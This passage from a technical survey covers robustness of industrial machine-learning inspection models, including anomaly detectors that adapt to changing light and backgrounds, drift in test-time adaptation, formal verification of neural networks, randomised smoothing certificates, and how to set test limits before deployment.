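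If accuracy here means 100% minus the error, the model was already more than 96% accurate at night, so NeuralDE improved a working system. IRT SystemX also attributes the improvement to better handling of unfamiliar situations, but it does not separate the two effects or give a figure for rain or snow.

Cleaning images is suitable for counting objects because the objects are large. In surface inspection, a program that erases raindrops might also erase a blister in the paint. A plant should therefore run the cleaning program on images of known defects and check that the defects are still there.

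### NFAD: removing the effect of light and background

*NFAD* corrects an image's features rather than the image itself. A fixed "teacher" network computes the features of each patch, and a "student" network, trained only on normal images, predicts them. The difference between their outputs, the residual r, is large where a patch looks unusual, whether because of a defect or a new lamp.

The correction has four steps:

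1. Take normal training images and change their brightness, contrast, colour or shading, or replace their background.
2. Subtract the original image's features from those of the altered copy. The product is the same in both, so the difference shows the effect of the alteration.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest, 16 for light and 16 for backgrounds. They form the columns of a matrix V and cover 32 of the 768 dimensions.
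4. Remove the part of each new residual that lies along those directions:

r′ = r − VVᵀr

Suppose there are only two features, brightness and texture, and a new lamp changes only brightness. Removing the brightness component turns a residual of (6, 2) into (0, 2). A defect that changes the texture still shows up in the residual, but one that changes only the brightness does not.

Real defects overlap with these directions. On photographs of aircraft engine blades, V contained 42% of the residuals' squared size for both defective and normal patches, ten times what 32 random directions would contain, so the projection also weakens the signs of defects. It still helps because it removes more where conditions have changed, with 52% of the squared size removed from normal patches with a new background, compared with 40% without any shift. Scores from different conditions become easier to compare,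 while the ratio between defective and normal residuals stays within about 5% of its earlier value.

On the blades, NFAD reached an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 84.6% for the best of eight earlier detectors. Without the projection, it scored 86.7%, so the projection accounts for 4.3 points of the 6.4-point lead. AUROC was 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with changed light and 86.0% from new camera angles, which the altered training images did not include. In a separate test with synthetic Gaussian noise, which was also not used to estimate V, the projection added up to 4.5 points. On two standard datasets without a shift, it added 0.7 points.

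These results are good evidence for the method, though the only real shifts in the test involve one product. The benefit also varied with the teacher network, from 0.3 to 20 points across eight networks, and was generally largest for those that did badly without the method.

### SPARC: recalibrating with a few normal parts

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use a similar projection but estimate the directions from two to eight checked normal images of the new batch. They do this separately for each position in the image:

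f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

Here f is the feature at that position, μ is the average feature of the calibration images at the same position, and V contains the directions in which those images differ. Eight images give at most seven directions, because their deviations from the average add up to zero. The software corrects the stored training features in the same way and rebuilds the detector's reference, without any training.

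Suppose two calibration images have brightness and texture values of (10, 4) and (14, 4). They differ only in brightness, and their average is (12, 4). Setting brightness to this average of 12 changes a new part's values from (17, 9) to (12, 9) and a stored normal feature from (3, 4) to (12, 4). The two now differ only in texture, by 5.

The calibration images must therefore vary in the same way as the conditions. If a new lamp affects all eight equally, the correction does not remove its effect. This may be why most detectors gained much more on MVTec AD 2, where the light varies between images, than on the engine blade images, which the study groups by type of shift. The table shows AUROC before and after correction with eight images. VisA has no deliberate shift.

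| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | Engine blades | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7% → 83.6% | 64.1% → 66.3% | 94.3% → 93.9% |
| PaDiM | 59.9% → 81.6% | 61.6% → 62.5% | 89.3% → 89.6% |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7% → 82.0% | 71.7% → 73.5% | 95.3% → 93.7% |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9% → 85.8% | 73.6% → 88.1% | 98.1% → 98.2% |

The corrected detectors used eight extra images, so Han and colleagues also tested simpler corrections with the same images. Averaged over four datasets, subtracting the mean at each position lowered AUROC by 6.6 points, using one set of directions for the whole image raised it by 0.8, and SPARC raised it by 4.6. SPARC's larger gain is good evidence that treating each position separately matters. The gains on MVTec AD 2 are probably somewhat too high, because calibration and test images could show the same scene under different lamps. Without shared scenes, the gains were smaller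 but still positive for most detectors.

Someone also has to check that the calibration parts are normal. With one defective image among the eight, PatchCore's gain on MVTec AD 2 fell from 14.8 points to 11.7. With three, the gain was 2.6 points, and with four, the correction made detection worse. If 2% of parts are defective, eight unchecked parts include two or more defective ones only about 1% of the time. A recurring defect is more dangerous because if a worn tool scratches half the parts, the scratch becomes one of the differences that SPARC removes.

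### Matching new features to stored ones

*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* presents RoDA, which updates a small share of the network's weights, the scale and offset parameters of its normalisation layers. It matches patches from unlabelled new images to the normal patches in a detector's memory, then adjusts the weights to bring the matched features closer together. The matching minimises

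Σ_ij γ_ij C_ij + ε Σ_ij γ_ij ln γ_ij

where C_ij is the distance between new patch i and stored patch j, and γ_ij is the weight of their match. All new patches must have the same total weight, and so must all stored patches. The term with ε allows a fast solution by Sinkhorn's algorithm.

Suppose the memory contains brightness values of 10 and 20, and a new lamp raises them to 18 and 28. Both new values are closest to 20, but each stored value must be matched with an equal share of the new ones. Matching 18 with 10 and 28 with 20 gives the smallest total distance, 16, compared with 20 for the reverse pairing. Both pairs then differ by 8, which the network can learn to correct.

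The equal shares also force the software to match defective patches with normal ones, and the update then makes those defects look more normal. RoDA reduces this effect by keeping only the strongest matches and adding altered copies of the new images, such as rotated ones. In one check of 376 defective patches, 176 still had a match when no copies were added, and 61 did when they were. The rule as printed in the paper would leave every patch with at least one match, so the software presumably keeps a pair only when each patch is the other's best match.

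Under four severe synthetic changes, RoDA raised PatchCore's average AUROC from 81.1% to 91.3% on MVTec AD and from 62.3% to 71.0% on the larger Real-IAD. On MVTec AD, the basic matching contributed 5.3 points, keeping only strong matches added 1.2, and the altered copies added 3.8. RoDA adapted to a fifth of the test images, and nearly three quarters of MVTec AD's test images show defects, so the adaptation data probably contained a far larger share of defective images than a production line's would. However, each shift stayed constant, so the results provide little evidence of how a model would perform if it adapted for months.

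### Adapting for a long time

In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself on each incoming batch without labels. Many methods minimise the entropy of its output probabilities p_k:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Minimising the entropy of a model's predictions makes the model more confident, whether or not it is right. With two classes, for example, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 95% and 5% have an entropy of 0.20. In *Towards Robust Machine Learning*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, Press (2025) found that minimising entropy at first groups similar images together and raises accuracy. If the minimisation continues, the images' features move away from those of the training images, and accuracy falls.

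*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark with runs of 7.5 million photographs of everyday objects and animals, in which one disturbance gradually replaces another. The table compares accuracy on an earlier test, a tenth as long, with accuracy on the new benchmark at medium difficulty.

| Method | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
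| New normalisation statistics for each batch | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

RDumb is essentially ETA with the weights reset to their original values every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. ETA came second on the short test but was almost always wrong by the end of the long one. EATA, which penalises large departures from the original weights, avoided this failure with this network. With a vision transformer, however, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

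Averaging the weights slowly does not solve the problem. In many methods a "teacher" model guides the updates, and its weights move slightly towards those of the adapting "student" at each step:

θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

If the teacher keeps 99.9% of its weights at each step (β = 0.999), the original weights make up 37% of it after 1,000 steps, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated a sequence of disturbed images 20 times. One method averaged 22.1% accuracy with the slowly changing teacher and 36.9% with a frozen one. A frozen teacher and regular resets both stop the model from drifting ever further from its original state.

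### Gradual drift in visual inspection

In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) tested detectors on photographs of magnetic tiles. They altered the images in ten steps of increasing severity, gave each detector the normal images from one step at a time, and then tested it on all ten. DNE, IUF and UCAD are designed to learn in steps like this. "Replay" means that the detector also keeps 100 images from each earlier step. The table shows AUROC.

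| Detector | Colour drift | Blur drift | Geometric drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 52.0% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| IUF | 52.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| UCAD | 56.6% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| EfficientAD with replay | 56.5% | 56.6% | 51.0% |
| PatchCore with replay | 83.6% | 83.2% | 50.9% |
| DINOSaur | 92.8% | 89.1% | 51.9% |

Under colour and blur drift, all three specialised methods performed clearly worse than PatchCore with replay. DINOSaur, which Weatherly and Lin designed as a simple baseline, performed better than PatchCore with replay. It keeps its network unchanged and stores a separate memory for each step. For each new image, it uses the memory whose average image is most similar. But at its fixed threshold, it missed 14% of defects under colour drift and 32% under blur.

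No detector coped with geometric drift, perhaps partly because rotating and shifting an image leaves empty borders. These borders also made the pixel scores unusable. The benchmark includes no detector that stayed unchanged after the first step, so it doesn't show how much the updates helped. It also supplies clean normal images at every step, whereas a detector on a production line must determine which parts are normal.

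### How a detector learns a defect as normal

Suppose a detector measures the depth x of a groove in each part and keeps a running average m of what is normal:

m ← m + α(x − m)

With α = 0.01, the average moves 1% of the way towards each new measurement. The detector raises an alarm if x exceeds m by more than 30 micrometres. A tool then starts to wear, and the groove deepens by g = 0.2 micrometres per part. The gap e between x and m changes by

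e ← (1 − α)e + g

and levels off at g/α, which is 20 micrometres. The alarm never sounds, although the groove is 2 millimetres deep after 10,000 parts. A detector with a fixed average would raise the alarm after about 150 parts.

A common safeguard is to stop learning during an alarm. This works for a sudden groove of 100 micrometres, which the detector would otherwise accept as normal after 120 parts. It doesn't help with the slow groove, which never triggers an alarm. The detector misses any defect that grows per part by less than α times the alarm threshold, which is 0.3 micrometres here. A smaller α lowers this limit but also slows adaptation to harmless changes.

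*When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated radio monitoring. A detector that learned from every sample stopped reporting an unauthorised transmitter that was still active after about 150 samples. A detector that excluded suspicious samples kept the alarm on, but its model of the background became outdated. When the signal grew gradually, every version learned to treat it as normal.

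Updating a model that does not need it can also make it worse. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, applied five detectors to three sets of recordings of attacks on industrial control systems. They re-estimated the normal range of prediction errors every hour and paused these updates when alarms were frequent. Average AUROC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only the detector-dataset pairs whose typical errors had become far larger than in training. The other eight pairs all got worse when updated, one of them from 0.887 to 0.518. But the check used each whole recording, which a plant would not have in advance. On a set of batch-process recordings, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 cases that the check selected.

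Knowing exactly which samples are normal doesn't guarantee that an update will improve a detector. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 180 combinations of dataset, optimiser and random seed. A detector that learned from samples with low anomaly scores clearly improved in 27 of them, and one that learned only from samples labelled as normal improved in 90. These detectors score a sample by how badly they reconstruct it, and learning from normal samples can also make them better at reconstructing faults. If an update lowers a difficult normal sample's score from 6 to 4 and a fault's from 7 to 3, the detector will then rank the fault as more normal than the normal sample.

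### Safeguards

Many safeguards restrict which data the detector may learn from. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) uses only the samples with the most extreme scores, treating the lowest as normal and the highest as anomalous. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) uses two distance thresholds to separate small sensor drifts from larger deviations that suggest contamination. Both approaches should help with sudden faults, but scores can stay low when a fault grows slowly. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a sample to the memory if it differs enough from every sample already stored. This helps the detector follow drift, but samples from a new fault can also differ enough to be added.

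Basing the decision to learn on outside information is safer. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate detector for changes in operating conditions. After a change, the system suspends its anomaly decisions and retrains on representative data from the new normal conditions. Someone has to inspect the parts another way in the meantime. A recorded change in machine settings can also trigger the retraining. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), the memory changes only after an operator has judged a misclassified sample. This takes more work, and an operator who sees only reported mistakes may never see a defect that the detector missed.

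A limit on the total change since release would catch slow growth. If the limit in the example were a 50-micrometre rise in average groove depth, the alarm would sound at 80 micrometres, after 400 parts. An engineer could then raise the limit after checking the parts.

### Testing an adaptive model before release

If a model changes only once, engineers can test it again after the change. A model that keeps adapting will be different next month, so they need to test the learning procedure as well as the model:

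1. Replay recorded data in the original order, and score each sample before the model learns from it.
2. Compare three versions with the same starting weights, as Mao and colleagues did: one frozen, one adaptive, and one that learns only from samples known to be normal. If only the last beats the frozen version, the rule for selecting samples needs work. If neither does, better selection alone is unlikely to help.
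3. Include a long period without any shift, to check that unnecessary updates do no harm.
4. Run the test for longer than the model will operate between resets. The short test in the table above would have made ETA look like a good choice.
5. Add defects that grow at different rates, and one that appears suddenly and stays. Record how large each defect is when the alarm first sounds and how long the alarm lasts.
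6. Put a few defective parts into any calibration set.

The growth rates should come from maintenance records where possible, because a detector that catches a groove growing by 1 micrometre per part may miss one growing by 0.2 micrometres. Once the model is in use, the plant can test each update on saved images of known defects and restore the previous version if the new one no longer detects them.

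## Proving that bounded disturbances cannot change the output

Formal verification proves a statement about every disturbance within a bound, for example that no change of up to 0.1 in any reading can change a weld model's output from "sound" to "defective". Testing with injected faults covers only the disturbances tested, so a model that handles 1,000 random noise patterns correctly may still fail on the next one. Awadid and Robert recommend combining the two methods where possible, but note that a proof may be infeasible if the model is complex, the tools do not support it or the input has many dimensions.

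### Interval bounds on a linear score

Take a model that computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ from two readings and passes a part if the score is at least 0.5. With both readings at 1, the score is 1. If each reading may move by up to ε, the worst case is a fall in x₁ together with a rise in x₂:

s_min = 2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 3ε

With ε = 0.1, the score stays between 0.7 and 1.3, so the part passes under any disturbance within that bound. With ε = 0.2, the score can fall to 0.4, and the part may fail. The part is certain to pass for ε up to about 0.167.

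Random tests could miss the failure at 0.2. If both readings move independently and uniformly within the bound, only one disturbance in 64 brings the score below 0.5, so 20 random tests would all pass about 73% of the time. The search used in adversarial training would find the worst case here, but in a large network it can get stuck, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that no such disturbance exists.

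### How the bounds loosen through many layers

A neural network consists of many such sums in successive layers, each usually followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Interval propagation calculates the range of every neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. This is fast, but it treats all the neurons in a layer as if they could take their worst values at the same time.

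The score above shows this effect when the model computes it in two steps, first a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, then s = 0.5a + 1.5b. With ε = 0.15, a is at least 1.7 and b is at least −0.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4. The true minimum is 0.55, because a is lowest when x₂ falls and b is lowest when x₂ rises, so the two cannot happen together. The calculated range is a third too wide, and the proof fails although the part is safe. If each of ten layers widened the range by a third, the result would be about 18 times too wide.

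Verification tools have two main remedies. One is linear bound propagation, which keeps a formula in terms of the inputs for each neuron instead of just two numbers. Here it recovers the exact minimum of 0.55. The bounds loosen somewhat when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, because the tool then has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines.

The other remedy, branch and bound, splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Dividing each reading's range into four gives 16 boxes, and even plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.5125 in the worst box, which is enough for a proof. But the same division would give 1,024 boxes for five inputs, and for an image with 3,072 values the number of boxes would have 1,850 digits. Tools therefore split only where the bound is too loose, and many split on the sign of a neuron's input rather than on the input ranges.

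### Collision-avoidance networks and larger ones

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how well such tools now work. One of the competition's standard problems is ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system whose networks CEA-List tested for mirror symmetry. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The tools check ten properties, each defined by a range for every input and a condition on the outputs. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

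Some of these checks originally took days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each refutation includes a specific encounter that violates the condition, so engineers can examine what went wrong. A proof covers every point in its region, without needing data in every combination of bins as the coverage studies do. But it concerns a single advisory, and does not show that two aircraft will stay apart for a whole encounter. The technique is also available outside research groups. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* has been a worked example in its engineering software since release R2026a.

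The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Digits and small photographs | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
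| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The number of inputs that can vary seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The networks in the third row have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary, and the tool settled every check. In the last row, 36% of the checks remained undecided after 100 seconds each, although the organisers had made this set harder by removing images that a basic method could verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its checks change only one pixel. The two vision transformers in the competition have only about 70,000 parameters and classify about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. A proof is therefore a realistic aim for a sensor model with a few hundred thousand parameters, but usually not for a modern inspection network in which every pixel may change.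 VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so the newest tools may do somewhat better.

The remaining-life networks from Collins Aerospace are the closest to a factory's sensor models. They use a window of readings to estimate how long a part will last. Some checks allow changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 readings, and six tools settled all 62 checks. But changing 16 readings out of at least 400 represents a brief glitch, while a drifting sensor changes every reading it supplies.

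### Proofs that contradict each other

Verification tools can be wrong. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN had no wrong results, while SobolBox had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox relies on sampling and can report a property as true when it finds no counterexample.

The formal tools also gave conflicting results. PyRAT proved 97 of 100 properties about tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, while α,β-CROWN refuted 5 of the same 100, so their results conflict on at least 2 properties. On the 200 checks in the last row of the table, NNV reported 190 properties as true and α,β-CROWN refuted 29, so at least 19 results conflict, perhaps because one of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

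The organisers' main scoring counted no errors for PyRAT or NNV. A second scoring, which accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth, counted 2 errors for PyRAT and 19 for NNV. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the second scoring because rounding can make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer and not on another. A plant can avoid most of these borderline cases by requiring a margin, such as a minimum score of 0.51 when the pass mark is 0.5.

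Certification can also go wrong for reasons other than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier programs could certify outputs that were not robust, partly because they used approximations that do not guarantee a correct bound. Tobler and colleagues verified the code of their own program with a machine-checked proof.

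### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of a network, so it also works for large ones:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each copy, and take the most common class as the output.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound p for the probability of that class.
4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

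Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and no disturbance shorter than 0.64 can change the majority class. A short disturbance moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote cannot change much.

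Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. In the fuller version that *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) gives, with p_A for the majority class and p_B for the runner-up,

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This reduces to the simpler formula when p_B = 1 − p_A.

Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the certificate holds only with a certain confidence. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 1,000 agree, the lower bound on p is only about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also uses confidence bounds in the formula. Averaging several networks can make the noisy predictions more consistent, and *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) uses this to enlarge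 the radius for sensor data. For example, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.82.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the plant has to run 1,000 classifications for every part. The noise can also hide a fine scratch. Forecasts have no majority class, but *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends the guarantee to models that predict a distribution. Windmann and colleagues tested a version that discards the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest, but other methods reduced degradation more on their air, wind and traffic data.

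### A sensor offset is far outside the radius

The drift fault in SensorFault-Bench adds up to 0.75 standard deviations to all 96 readings in a window. For one signal, the length of this disturbance is

√(96 × 0.75²) ≈ 7.3

which is more than 11 times the radius of 0.64. If every reading changes by the same amount, that radius covers an offset of only 0.065 standard deviations. Extending it to 7.3 with p = 0.9 would take noise of 5.7 standard deviations, which would drown the signal. With σ = 0.5, p would have to be so close to 1 that establishing it would take about 10⁴⁹ copies. The model may still give the right answer under such an offset, but the certificate offers no assurance that it will.

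The guarantee is weak for offsets because it has to cover changes in every direction, including many that no sensor fault would cause. Engineers can instead add a different random offset to each copy of the window, shifting every reading in that copy by the same amount. The theorem then applies to a single number, the size of the offset. If the random offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, measured in standard deviations of the signal, and at least 90% of the copies agree, no offset below 0.64 can change the majority. Agreement of 93.3% extends this to 0.75. The guarantee covers only constant offsets on that signal, not spikes or noise. The output also stays the same if the process itself rises by that much, even when the output should change.

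Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification*, extend smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combine it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels. Ordinary conformal prediction scores labelled calibration examples and finds the threshold that the correct label reaches in, say, 90% of them. For a new case, it returns every label that reaches the threshold. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration examples, and a disturbance breaks that assumption. But if smoothing limits how far a disturbance can move the scores, engineers can lower the threshold by that amount and keep the guarantee. Lowering the threshold makes the sets larger, and a set that contains every possible fault doesn't help identify the actual one, even though it is always correct.

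The combination withstood several types and strengths of disturbance consistently better than standard conformal prediction on an automotive time series classifier, while accuracy remained high. Franco and colleagues also derive a bound on performance in new domains by calibrating on configuration changes in the training data. This is the most relevant certification method for sensor data, but the evidence comes from one application, and the comparison doesn't show whether training on simulated faults would have worked as well.

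### A guarantee for most inputs

The certificates so far apply to one input, or one region of inputs, at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead derive a guarantee for most future inputs:

1. Draw a large random sample of inputs.
2. For each one, record the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest change that alters the predicted class.
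3. For each confidence level κ, take the smallest distance ρ among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a new input X then satisfies

Pr(distance(X) < ρ | confidence(X) ≥ κ) < ε/p_min

for every κ that is common enough in the sample. Here ε sets how strict the guarantee is, and p_min is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the confidence level. With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = δ = 0.01, the limit is 1% and the method needs 989,534 samples. A limit of 5% needs 31,635 in the study's other setting. The sample size does not depend on the number of inputs or parameters, because the method uses only two numbers per sample.

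Blohm and colleagues tested networks with up to 9.5 million parameters on handwritten digits and small photographs. Earlier formal methods for global guarantees could handle only a few hundred parameters. The guarantee held on separate test images in 211 of 230 runs. It was violated in the other 19 (8%), more than the 1% that δ allows. Excluding two groups of runs with many violations lowers the share to 2.8%, but Blohm and colleagues chose those groups after seeing the results. Some violations may be due to chance, because few test images reach the highest confidence levels. Another likely cause is that the sample consisted of noisy copies of existing images instead of new ones.

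For the largest network, the distances came from the same kind of search as in adversarial training. The search can miss a closer change, so it may overstate the distance. A formal tool avoids this problem, but it took about four hours per run on a network with 1.7 million parameters. The distances also measure small pixel changes. In principle, a plant could measure the smallest sensor offset that changes a diagnosis, but the study did not include this.

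The guarantee is also very sensitive to distribution shift. If Λ is the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the real one, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, the limit becomes

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ)

In the stricter setting, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. If the share of day-shift images rises from 50% to 51%, Λ is at least 0.01 and there is no longer a guarantee. In the looser setting, the same change raises the limit from 5% to at least 31%.

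## Deciding whether a model is ready to deploy

A test result can settle whether to deploy a model only if someone decided beforehand what result would be good enough. Missing 0.3% of bad welds may be acceptable for garden chairs but not for car axles. The decision needs a limit for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD), a rule for combining the conditions, and an argument that the tests represent the intended use. The same applies to formal proofs, since a certified radius helps only if it exceeds the disturbances the plant must tolerate.

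### From a hazard to a limit

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The table applies the method's six stages to an invented weld inspection model.

| Stage | What the team does | Weld inspection |
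|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out how the model could contribute to a hazard | A bad weld leaves the plant because the model passed it |
| 2. Requirements | Turns the hazard into measurable limits | The model misses less than 0.1% of bad welds in every condition |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data | Bad welds from every condition, in three separate sets |
| 4. Learning | Trains and selects a model | Engineers compare candidates on an internal test set |
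| 5. Verification | Checks the limits on data that played no part in development | The chosen model runs on the verification set |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the complete system | Camera, computer and operator work together |

The highest acceptable miss rate depends on how common bad welds are and how many undetected ones the plant can accept. Suppose 1.4% of welds are bad, as in the Renault dataset, and the plant can accept 14 undetected bad welds per million welds. A million welds include 14,000 bad ones, so the model may miss at most 0.1% of them. If a poor batch of steel raised the share of bad welds to 5%, the same model could miss 50 per million welds. The safety case should therefore state the 1.4% as an assumption, and someone should keep checking it.

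Hawkins and colleagues base acceptance limits on the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the judgement of experts and users. They require limits on both performance and robustness for the outputs that matter for safety. In one of their examples, a detector must recognise people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and perform as required across the range of lighting in use. A single accuracy figure can hide the worst errors because it counts all errors equally, though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. A team can relax a limit if a person would catch the error, but it has to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

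Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, give a worked limit for a sensor model. Their neural network estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, in place of a physical sensor. For every disturbance within its stated range, they require

Pr(|change in estimated angle| ≤ 3°) ≥ 0.95

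The 3° limit comes from simulations of how errors in the angle affect the motor's speed. The derivation has a gap, because the only constant errors reported as acceptable lie between −10° and −5°, outside that limit. The ranges for offset, gain and noise come from the specifications of typical current sensors, which is a sensible way to set the severity of the disturbances.

The network stayed within the limit under gain errors, noise, and missing or stuck readings, but not always under constant offsets or time shifts. The results for missing and stuck readings are weak evidence of robustness because those tests altered only about 1% of the data. If a fault affects only the predictions made while it lasts, all of those predictions could be wrong and the share within 3° would still fall by only about 1 percentage point. A limit for brief faults should therefore apply only to the predictions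 made during the fault.

### How many tests a limit takes

A model with a true error rate of p passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, this probability must be at most 5% for a model with a rate of exactly 0.1%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The plant therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. If it allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 tests, and if it allows two, it needs about 6,300. Testing twelve conditions separately takes 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 tests. If the model has to pass all twelve, the plant does not need a stricter confidence level, because a model that is too inaccurate in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of approval.

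But this rule also rejects good models. A model with an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes one condition 74% of the time and all twelve only 3% of the time. If the rule instead required 6,300 tests per condition and allowed up to two failures in each, the same model would pass all twelve about 73% of the time. A team that can run larger tests should probably choose this version, and it has to choose before seeing the results.

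Pooling the conditions requires fewer tests but limits only the average error rate, not the rate in each condition. If 2,995 tests spread evenly over twelve equally common conditions produce no failures, they show that the average error rate is below 0.1%. Each condition then has about 250 tests, which on their own show only that its error rate is below 1.2%. The average is a reasonable basis for the decision if the mix of conditions is stable and errors are equally harmful in each. If the mix can change, or errors in one condition are much more harmful, the decision should be based on the worst condition.

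The plant can set different error limits for different conditions. If dusk accounts for 1% of production, allowing 1% errors at dusk and 0.1% otherwise raises the permitted average only from 0.1% to 0.109%. The plant then needs 299 tests at dusk instead of 2,995, which is useful because rare conditions are the hardest to photograph.

### Correlated samples and repeated tests

These numbers assume independent tests, but 20 photographs of one part tend to succeed or fail together. With m photographs per part and a correlation of ρ between their errors, n photographs are worth roughly

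n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 3,000 photographs of 150 parts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 286, enough to show an error rate below about 1% but not below 0.1%. More parts would help much more than more photographs.

Wrong labels also matter at such low rates. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists resolved disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. If 0.5% of the labels on the weld images are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to miss the limit.

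Repeated testing makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is good enough. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If a team tries 20 such models and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The evidence is weaker still if engineers study the images that a model got wrong and add similar ones to the training set, because the test set then becomes part of development. AMLAS uses three datasets for this reason.

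A team that expects to need several attempts can divide the risk it accepts among them. For five attempts with an overall risk of 5%, each needs 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 tests without a failure. The team can use the same test set for all five, provided it learns only whether each model passed. If it looks at individual errors, it needs new test data.

### What the rules ask

Most rules for industrial models list the required properties but let the manufacturer set the numerical thresholds. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions, but neither article sets a minimum.

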